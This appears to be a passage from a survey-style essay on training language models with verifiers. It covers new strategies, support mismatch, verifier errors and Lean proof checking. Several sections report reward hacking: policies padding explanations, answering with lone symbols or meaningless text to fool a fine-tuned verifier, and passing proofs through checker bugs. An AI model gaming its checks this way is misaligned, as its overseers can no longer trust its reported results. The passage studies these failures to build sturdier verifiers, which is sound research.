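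During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string into a single target letter within 256 tokens. At level 1, it could do this by applying one rule at a time. That method took one step too many to fit the limit at level 2 and two too many at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 were harder still. To solve problems above level 1, the model had to find shorter sequences of steps.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of 16 test problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 only, the policy solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The starting model's failure on all 32 problems at those two levels is still consistent with an average success rate of up to about one in 11,000 attempts. Developers of most verifiers label far fewer than 11,000 answers of any one kind,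 so successes this rare would still count as support mismatch for those verifiers.

The policy did this by merging steps. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then the policy can contract bae directly to a. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro contraction. The policy also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once, turning dffae into bc. Neither kind of step occurred in the pretraining data. Macro contractions began to increase around training step 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about step 12,500. By the end of training, most of them reused patterns that the policy had found earlier.

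The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a policy could have earned it with invalid shortcuts. A second method, which trained the model to imitate its own successful traces, produced many such shortcuts because it copied every step of those traces, including the invalid ones. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer because it compares successes with failures on the same problem. A step that appears more often in failures becomes rarer, even if some successes contain it.

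The length limit exaggerates the result, because the starting model might have solved the harder problems in its usual way given enough tokens. But a solution that merges steps is still a new kind of output, and a verifier would have to judge it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates meaningless names and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. On four levels of problems too long for that method, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. There were 40 problems at each level, and after reinforcement learning the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Every solution contained a valid merged step. The trained model also correctly applied, in 7 of 9 circuits, one simplification that nobody had shown it and that training had never required.

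In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For the numbers 12, 1, 3 and 5 and the target 8, one solution is 12/(1 + 3) + 5, which has the pattern A/(B+C)+D. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed the pattern A/B+C and 14 related ones from the training puzzles, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest. They drew 1,024 answers to each of ten test puzzles per pattern, both before and after training. The table shows how often the model used some of the removed patterns.

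| Missing pattern | Correct uses before, in 10,240 answers | Correct uses after | Uses before, on all test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B+C | 127 | 5,631 | 1,335 |
| A/(B+C)+D | 0 | 619 | 18 |
| A/(B/C+D) | 0 | 438 | 19 |
| (A/B+C)/D | 0 | 21 | 29 |

Three patterns went from no correct uses to some, although no training puzzle was built on them. The last column weakens the case for a new strategy because it shows that the starting model already wrote all three patterns, but only on the wrong puzzles, and that it learned when to use them. Park and colleagues say their findings are compatible with both views and decline to choose between them.

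In their biography experiments, Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@k up to k = 512. When the starting model had been trained to recall facts and to use the prompt as separate skills, the advantage from reinforcement learning persisted at every k. It disappeared by k = 32 when the starting model had been trained directly on the combined task. They conclude that reinforcement learning created a new ability in the first model and only amplified an existing one in the second.

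"Created" may be too strong, because the first model could sometimes combine its skills before reinforcement learning. It already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were. The change in its errors is better evidence that its method improved. At first, 86% of its errors involved facts from the prompt, and the first mistake came on average 18.5% of the way through the reasoning. After training, 70% involved memorised facts, and the first mistake came on average 71.8% of the way through, so most of the remaining errors were failures to recall a fact late in the reasoning.

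### Whether component skills explain the conflict

Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning builds new strategies exactly when the starting model has mastered the parts, which might reconcile these results. Yuan and colleagues also report, in a 2025 paper on nested functions, that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. But the depth-1 model in Ma and Anand's experiment had practised the parts too, and it learned no combinations.

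*Select and Improve* tests the idea with arithmetic on 11 numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, under scrambled names. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to reason forwards, backwards, or both ways, choosing at random. They then trained it on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

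The model whose earlier training covered only backward reasoning improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suit that method and stayed at about 12% on the others. The model whose earlier training covered both methods learned which to use for each problem, and its overall accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. None of the models developed a method that was missing from its earlier training.

Practicing the separate parts also wasn't enough for models to solve the longer chains described earlier. They learned to solve these only if they had seen two-part chains. The paper doesn't compare the models at large k on these chains, so the starting model might have caught up if given enough attempts.

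The grammar study by Abdulsalam and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they kept the total share of contractions in the pretraining data the same but made uninterrupted runs of them rarer, the later gains in merged steps largely disappeared. The model had practised the same rules about as often, but less often in sequence.

Component skills therefore seem necessary but not sufficient. As Qu proposes, the starting model must also sometimes combine them correctly. Cheng and colleagues' first model did this on at least a quarter of the questions, while Ma and Anand's depth-1 model never did in 256,000 attempts. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning added so little when Ma and Anand's model could already write some depth-2 programs. Direct training on the combined task may have left less to discover, as it did for Cheng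 and colleagues' second model.

Developers can't easily predict new strategies from a short test of the starting model. A combination that appears once in 10,000 answers will usually not show up in such a test, but training can still make it common.

### How one verifier limits what the next can reward

The choice of verifier also affects which solutions a model can still produce. In their August 2026 study, Wei and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to follow instructions about the form of a response or to solve mathematics problems. Fixed programs checked the form in the first case and the final answer in the second. The researchers then gave each trained model prompts from the other task and sampled 32 answers to each prompt.

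Training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics raised its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 6.5 percentage points on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but lowered the share of prompts it got right at least once in 32 attempts by 9.8 points. The same pattern appeared with the other model and on a second benchmark. Prompts that the model had sometimes got right tended to become ones it always got right or always got wrong.

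Training on instructions harmed mathematical performance more. The policy increasingly began with the answer instead of a derivation, and it solved fewer AIME problems at every budget from 4 to 32 attempts. The ability remained, however, since both trained policies solved more problems when Wei and colleagues forced them to begin with a derivation or with a token that the starting model favoured.

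The order of training affects what a policy can still learn. In the group-based algorithm, the policy learns from a prompt only if some of its answers succeed and others fail, because the advantage A is zero when all rewards are equal. After training on instructions, 33.6% of mathematics prompts had mixed results. Twenty steps of mathematics training reduced that share to 1.6%. The policy then solved 47.7% of the prompts in all 32 attempts and 50.8% in none, so it had almost nothing left to learn from.

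Attempts to prevent this had limited success. A strong KL penalty during instruction training mostly preserved mathematical ability but produced the smallest gains in following instructions. Wei and colleagues also tried starting from models trained on 50 correct solutions that began with derivations. This delayed the shift, but by step 100 every sampled answer to the AIME problems opened directly rather than with a derivation.

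Each configuration was run only once, so the exact numbers may not repeat. The policy stopped producing answers that its verifier's reward rule didn't favour, and neither verifier had to make a mistake for that to happen. A learned verifier could have the same effect, and retraining it on the policy's latest outputs would not help it judge strategies that the policy had stopped producing.

### Distance from the starting model and distance from P

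All these experiments compare a policy with its starting model rather than with P, and the two comparisons can give opposite results.

A policy that only reweights the starting model's outputs can still come to produce mostly outputs that a verifier rarely saw in training or testing. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the opening token that became dominant after instruction training had a probability of 1.9% in Qwen3-8B-Base. Suppose a developer had trained and tested a verifier on solutions from that starting model. About 19 of every 1,000 test solutions would open with this token. If the verifier misjudged half of them, they would add only about one percentage point to its measured error. Once nearly every answer opened with the token, the verifier's error rate could approach 50%. The density ratio for these answers would be about 50, even though the policy had learned no new strategy.

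A new solution can also consist of familiar steps. The Countdown pattern A/(B+C)+D was new to the policy as a correct solution, but it uses only two additions and a division. A verifier that checks each operation separately would encounter only familiar operations, as the argument from familiar steps predicts. It would still need a rule for the whole expression to check that the policy had used every number exactly once.

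That argument fails in the grammar study because Abdulsalam and colleagues' policy combined familiar steps into new ones. A verifier trained on the starting model's traces would have seen few valid examples of a rewrite such as bae to a. It might reject the step as a mistake, or accept similar-looking shortcuts that are invalid. Asking the policy to write out the intermediate steps would solve the problem, but the length limit that made the shortcut useful prevents this. Penalties on long answers may create the same pressure to combine steps.

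A direct measurement would require sorting a policy's answers by strategy and format at intervals during training, then counting how many labelled examples of each kind were in the verifier's training data. Park and colleagues have already done the sorting with a catalogue of patterns, and Wei and colleagues with a classification of openings. Neither group could count labelled examples, because their rewards came from fixed rules that had no training data.

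## Experiments on verifiers judging unfamiliar answers

A verifier may misjudge a new kind of answer because its training data contained nothing like it, a problem called support mismatch. It may also misjudge the answer because the mistake is hard to spot, or because the verifier ignores some property that matters in every answer, old or new. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to know which labelled answers the verifier learned from and compare familiar with unfamiliar answers that are equally hard to judge. None of the experiments below does both while a policy trains, though several come close enough to be informative.

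### Stronger generators and subtler mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem, then judged up to eight answers per problem from every model, half of them correct where possible. The verifiers had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

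Most verifiers recognised most correct answers, whichever model had written them, but they were much worse at catching wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Zhou and colleagues computed these rates on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

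Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of those. With a false acceptance rate of 32%, about 75% of the accepted answers are correct. With a rate of 83%, only 53% are correct, barely more than the 50% from accepting every answer.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the kinds of mistakes models make. A weak model often contradicts itself, which a verifier can detect without following the mathematics. A strong model that misses a case early tends to carry the mistake consistently through the rest of the solution. A separate language model that searched the solutions for surface-level errors found fewer as the generators got stronger. If this is the whole explanation, Qwen3-32B's mistakes would be hard to catch even for a verifier trained on thousands of them.

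Unfamiliarity may still have contributed, but the experiment can't show it. The verifiers were general-purpose models with undisclosed training data, so P is unknown and we can't tell which generator's answers were less familiar to them. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5-72B, so its style may even have been the more familiar of the two. The experiment also compared different models, not stages in one policy's training. Still, it suggests that a policy's remaining mistakes may get harder to catch as the policy improves, even if its outputs stay within the verifier's training distribution.

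### A fine-tuned verifier that a policy learned to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested verifiers on a fixed set of answers and then used them in reinforcement learning. The verifiers only had to decide whether the policy's final answer matched an answer key. A rule-based checker went first, and a language model then judged the answers the checker rejected. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this job raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 68% to 73% and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) from 49% to 62%.

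Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against each verifier and regularly had GPT-4o label the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. Although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate, training against it collapsed. Its rewards agreed with GPT-4o's labels for about 450 iterations, then surged while the share of answers GPT-4o labeled correct fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. With the original verifier, rewards and labels stayed close together throughout.

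Accepting a lone symbol looks like a case of support mismatch, since a lone symbol is very unlike an ordinary answer, but fine-tuning worsened this weakness rather than creating it. When Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of fake answer, the original model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and the fine-tuned model accepted 29.5%. For meaningless text, fine-tuning roughly halved the rate, from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy exploited meaningless text only against the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the original verifier's errors. Chance may also have contributed, since a policy has to happen upon an error before training can reinforce it.

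Another verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without first reasoning in writing. It was also trained on labelled answers, but it accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds of fake. When it supplied the reward, the gap between the reward and GPT-4o's labels stayed below 0.004. A version with only 0.5 billion parameters also resisted the fakes, so size doesn't explain the result. Huang and colleagues argue that verifiers that reason in writing are easier to fool because a misleading answer can steer their reasoning. The paper doesn't establish whether lone symbols were as rare in xVerify's training data as in the other verifier's. If they were, then a verifier can judge a kind of answer correctly even when it lacks examples of it.

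A better test of support mismatch would add labelled fakes to the training data and change nothing else. The judge-retraining experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, described earlier, comes close. False acceptances dropped sharply after retraining, which suggests that missing examples had caused most of the errors. The retrained judges were still fooled by new strings, as one would expect if they had learned to reject particular fakes and not fakes in general.

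### A checker that cannot see padding

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true reward is known exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a program can compute which ones were needed for the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation names the needed features and no others.

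Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against this exact reward and against several flawed versions of it. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming unnecessary features never lowers this score, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when three were enough. On 96 test cases, the verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

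The table compares the verifiers. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations and recorded how often it scored the worse one higher, counting a tie as half. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier checked | Preferred the worse explanation | True reward after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
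| Whether the named features settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Whether any needed feature is missing | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Exact reward, misreading 5% of features | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Exact reward, misreading 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 50.4% | 0.714 |

None of this is support mismatch, because the flawed verifier in the second row is a formula with no training data, and it overrates padded explanations however familiar they are. A test before training could therefore reveal the fault, if the tester thought to include padded explanations. By contrast, a test that draws its answers from P won't reveal a learned verifier's errors on unfamiliar answers.

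The last row has the worst verifier by the first measure but not the worst outcome. Nearly every explanation earned the same reward because it stated the right decision. The policy therefore had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true reward drifted instead of being driven down.

In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the verifier that ignored padding always ended with a lower true reward than the exact one. The difference ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect and ruled out three, so the direction of the harm is well supported but its size isn't. They also used a language model as the judge in one run, which ended with a true reward of 0.865 and showed no measurable harm.

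### Correct answers in the wrong notation

Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite error. In the audit mentioned near the beginning, *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that four checker configurations differed widely in how many equivalent rewrites they accepted. Xin changed 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot alter their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form. Any rejection is therefore an error, and no human or stronger model has to confirm it.

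Most rejections had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one configuration's failures on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle, and a final full stop could change the verdict. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Another checker crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of them but judged all the others correctly. It in effect abstained on unfamiliar notation, but training software that gives no reward after a crash would treat these answers as incorrect.

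That checker also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more. It accepted none of these answers when the correct number was below 10,000, so a developer who tested it only on small numbers would not have found this problem.

Xin's method separates format from content better than the other studies do, because the mathematics is identical before and after the rewrite. But the checkers are hand-written programs, so they have no P. The nearest equivalent is the set of notations their programmers had in mind. A programmer can fix a problem with full stops in a few minutes, whereas a learned verifier may need new labelled data. Real policies don't use all the rewrites equally often, so these percentages don't measure how many correct answers a checker would reject in training.

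In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied model-written answers that a common checker had rejected. Two language models both judged 87,000 of the 226,000 rejected answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most frequent causes of the wrong rejections were words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't a false rejection rate.

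They then tracked false rejections during reinforcement learning. By the end of training, 46.7% of the questions had produced at least one false rejection with one starting model and 50.5% with another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy was exploring more varied answer formats. That may be true, but these percentages are cumulative and would rise even if the formats never changed, because each new attempt could be falsely rejected. The verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of answers on average throughout training, which doesn't by itself point to a growing mismatch.

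Comparisons between models can confound unfamiliarity with complexity. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers accepted 86% of correct answers on average, but only 78% on a harder dataset. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. But stronger models solve harder problems, which tend to have longer and more complicated answers, so their answers may be harder to compare with the key even if they are just as conventional.

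Making a checker stricter can reduce false acceptances, but it may narrow the range of formats the checker can parse. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares two mathematics checkers on 100 test answers, 60 of them incorrect. One checker accepted 10 of the incorrect answers, and the stricter one accepted none. The stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, while the other could parse 90. It still accepted all 40 correct answers, so the narrower range caused no false rejections on this test, but it would if a policy wrote correct answers in a format the checker couldn't parse.

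### Valid proofs that graders reject

A checker that compares final answers can wrongly reject a correct answer written in new notation, but it doesn't evaluate the method. Proof graders evaluate the whole argument, so they can wrongly reject unfamiliar strategies as well as unfamiliar formats.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts judge 888 proofs that models had written for university-level problems, then had language models grade the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 of the valid proofs, about 21%. In 94 of these cases, the grader was too strict, objecting to an omitted routine step, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation. In one example, it rejected a valid argument about stability because the argument used a standard approximation without deriving it.

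Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the 94 proofs used an unusual formulation and how many only left out a routine step. Leaving out routine steps is normal in mathematical writing, so a language model must have seen it many times. The instructions to judge conservatively whenever a step was plausible but under-justified may also have encouraged strictness. The result shows that a capable grader can reject many valid proofs, but not that unfamiliar arguments were the reason.

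A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs. In five of these cases, it had misinterpreted an equivalent convention. In the paper's example, a proof builds a standard family of sets from closed intervals, and the grader rejects it because the intervals aren't open. This is closer to the case where a verifier that knows only algebra rejects a tile argument. But the model also accepted 251 invalid proofs, and GPT-5.5 accepted 112, so false acceptance was the larger problem for both.

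Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader, using labelled data they controlled. When they added more difficult proofs, most of them invalid, the share of valid proofs the grader accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. Adding about 1,200 corrected versions of faulty proofs then raised that share to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%. The test set had 94 proofs, so the initial fall may represent only a few proofs, but the later rise is harder to dismiss. A grader trained mostly on invalid proofs seems to learn to reject too readily. This result concerns the balance of labels in P, not the absence of a strategy, but it is one of the few that trace a change in false rejections to a change in the training data.

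Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers without an answer key often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they can also reject valid work because their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of their false rejections contained such a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report, from the same study, that verifiers falsely rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Policies probably need new strategies most on hard problems, so it will be difficult to tell whether a verifier rejected an answer because the strategy was new or because the problem was hard.

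### What false rejections do to a policy

If a verifier rejects every answer to a question, a group-based algorithm learns nothing from that question. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts and writes half of its correct answers in a notation that the verifier can't read. In a group of eight answers, the chance of at least one correct answer is 57%, but the chance of at least one accepted answer is only 34%. Xu and colleagues observed this effect early in training, when their verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, although only 35% had none.

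When the group contains an accepted answer, training makes wrongly rejected answers rarer, just as it does incorrect ones. This may be harmless when the answers differ only in notation, since a policy that can write "0.5" can usually write "1/2" just as well. Rejecting a valid proof strategy can do more harm, because the policy may have no other way to solve the problem.

Policies find ways around a checker's preferences. Gupta and Joshi describe one policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English, and another that learned to put the markup its checker required around a final answer. Such changes can superficially reduce support mismatch while eliminating unusual but correct outputs.

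Developers sometimes avoid false rejections by leaving out questions whose answers are difficult to check. But Xu and colleagues found that policies trained only on easily checked answers did poorly on questions with hard-to-check answers. They instead used a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. However, the model may also overturn correct rejections, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported its false acceptance rate.

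### Errors that a policy can reach

Across the 58 studies in their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so that nothing in the answer except its correctness affects the chance of an error. With a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate b, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers shrinks by the factor

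J = 1 − a − b.

If both rates are 20%, J is 0.6. Training is slower but still favours correct answers, and the policy can't do better by changing its style. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

A learned verifier's errors are rarely random in this sense, because they depend on what the answer contains. If a feature of an answer leads the verifier to accept it, training can make that feature more common. In another of the surveyed studies, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the policy began to submit empty answers. By contrast, some programming tests that accepted faulty programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2. Their false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps,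 apparently because the policy had no simple way to produce more.

Whether a policy finds an error in the verifier depends partly on how often it already writes the kind of answer that the verifier misjudges. Xu and colleagues' training runs generated 1,024 answers per step, so 500 such steps would produce 512,000. An exploitable kind of answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 51 times even if training didn't reinforce it. One with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear. Only the more common kind is a serious threat, though misjudging either would have almost no effect on the verifier's measured accuracy.

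The frequency of an error still matters. In the survey, a Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, a level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. In Arunkumar and colleagues' table, randomly misreading 15% of features did about as much damage as the verifiers that rewarded padding. Because each request has ten features, this noise affects about 80% of explanations. Egashira and colleagues claim only that overall error rates and J predict the course of training poorly when errors are systematic. They chose the errors in their experiments by hand, and they note that a real verifier may have several interacting faults that depend on the question as well as the answer.

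The survey's evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and policies larger than 32 billion parameters were rare.

### The experiment that is missing

Gupta and Joshi list measuring verifier error on a policy's own outputs during training as an open problem. They suggest that the errors of checkers with a reference answer shift as the policy improves, but regard this as only a hypothesis. Huang and colleagues measured part of this by comparing rewards with GPT-4o's labels at intervals, but they didn't measure how far each answer was from the verifier's training data.

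*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of models that create images and judge them, comes closest to testing how verifiers judge unfamiliar answers. The researchers kept the judge fixed while the policy trained, and measured how well its scores correlated with those of an outside panel. The correlation fell sharply as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grew. They then trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on new images the judge itself had labelled. Each update helped only briefly, and the peak correlation declined from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

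Support mismatch would produce this curve, but so could other causes. The horizontal axis shows distance from the starting model, which may differ greatly from distance to the judge's training data. The correlation can also fall because the images have become more similar in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Optimisation also selects for images that the judge overrates, including images of a familiar kind.

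*No Free Checker* recommends scoring a policy's outputs with both its training verifier and a panel of verifiers it never trained against. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its training verifier should score poorly with the panel. This comparison can expose exploitation, but it doesn't show whether the exploitation occurred because the outputs were unfamiliar to the training verifier.

To separate the causes, researchers could train two verifiers that differ only in their labelled data. In the school example, one would learn from algebra alone and the other from the same algebra plus labelled Python programs. Both would judge the same answers from a policy in training. Suppose both misjudge 5% of the algebra, but the algebra-only verifier misjudges 30% of the programs and the other only 5%. Most of the algebra-only verifier's errors on programs would then be due to the missing examples.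 If both misjudged about 30% of the programs, the cause would be that the programs are hard to judge.

A second policy, trained on exact rewards, would show how much of the error comes from optimisation against the verifier. Like the first, it might begin to write Python, but it wouldn't be rewarded for faulty programs that the verifier accepts. If the algebra-only verifier did much worse on the first policy's programs than on the second's, unfamiliarity alone couldn't explain its errors. The researchers would have to compare programs for the same problems and report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because the two policies would probably differ in how often they were right.

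Xin's rewrites could serve as a further control, since they change the format of an answer without changing the mathematics. A similar control has already worked with learned verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against a step verifier lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions. Much of the gain had come from the wording, but the study doesn't establish whether that wording was unfamiliar to the verifier.

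For each answer the policy produced during training, the researchers would count how many labelled examples with the same strategy and format the verifier had learned from, then plot both error rates against that count. They would also need a separate, exact source of labels, because they can't detect the verifier's false acceptances from its own verdicts. The Countdown puzzles described earlier meet these requirements on a small scale. A program can check every expression exactly, and researchers already have a catalogue of solution patterns, so they could leave chosen patterns out of a verifier's training data and observe how it judges them when the policy starts to use them.

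## Proof checkers and tests whose verdicts do not depend on training data

A program that checks Countdown expressions has no training distribution P, so no expression can fall outside P. It applies the rule its programmer wrote to every expression, including patterns nobody has seen before. Proof checkers likewise apply written rules to proofs in nearly all of mathematics.

The coin-toss argument works only if there is a second labelling that the developer can't rule out. A proof checker's developers fix the rules of logic in advance. Those rules alone determine whether a text counts as a proof, so only one labelling is possible, and the checker computes it.

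The drawback is that proof checkers make false rejections. They reject a correct proof if it is written in ordinary English, so the policy has to write in the checker's language. That used to be a severe restriction. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days.

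### How Lean checks a step

That proof is in Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts. If one part proves "A implies B" and another proves A, the kernel confirms that the two copies of A match, then accepts the combination as a proof of B. A proof can also cite theorems that the kernel has already checked, such as the nearly 300,000 in the library Mathlib.

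Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that every proof has to pass Lean's kernel. This holds whether a person, a search program or a language model found the proof, and whatever method they used.

The tile argument that the first n odd numbers add up to n² becomes a proof by induction. The claim holds for n = 0, and adding a strip of 2n + 1 tiles turns a square of side n into one of side n + 1. The induction step requires a proof that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which follows from the rules of arithmetic and which the kernel can check. A policy that counted the corner tile twice would need a proof that n² + (2n + 2) = (n + 1)². No such proof exists, and the kernel can reject any attempt at one without an example of a miscounted corner.

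### Bugs in the checker

A kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour of the bug report. The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because Kumar's week-old copy of nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had since fixed.

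Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof checker, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. But the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, which are harder to arrange than one bug.

Lean has since added a stronger safeguard called con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). If set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking algorithm can't accept a contradiction, whatever the input. The compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce an error, so the developers also produced a version in Rust.

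Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but a policy may benefit from a bug without trying to exploit it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success when no theorem had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on it. Training would reinforce the use of such a bug, as it would any other false acceptance. But once developers fix a bug in a checker, they can recheck every old proof and be sure that no future proof will pass because of that bug, whereas retraining a learned verifier gives no such assurance about its errors.

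### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, reading one would take almost seven years. No developer could have labelled similar proofs to train a verifier.

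The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. They checked whether the formal statement matched the intended one, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid or exploited a bug. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted these four questions eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

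The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several checkers, including con-leche and its Rust counterpart, then accepted the proof. They ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

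Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody had written it to suit the proof. The certification doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Torres cites a prediction in *Quanta Magazine* that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it.

Proofs written in prose depend on readers to check them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Torres also reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, and that readers using AI models found problems with it within hours. Such readers can be very useful, but if they had found no problems, that would not have guaranteed that the proof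 was correct.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't certify that the statement is the intended one. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The formal version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

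A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which has no proof, because the weakness makes the statement easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system, Aristotle, solved a weaker version of a problem than the one the mathematician Paul Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Long statements are hard to inspect. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement is not false, but the statement could still be too weak.

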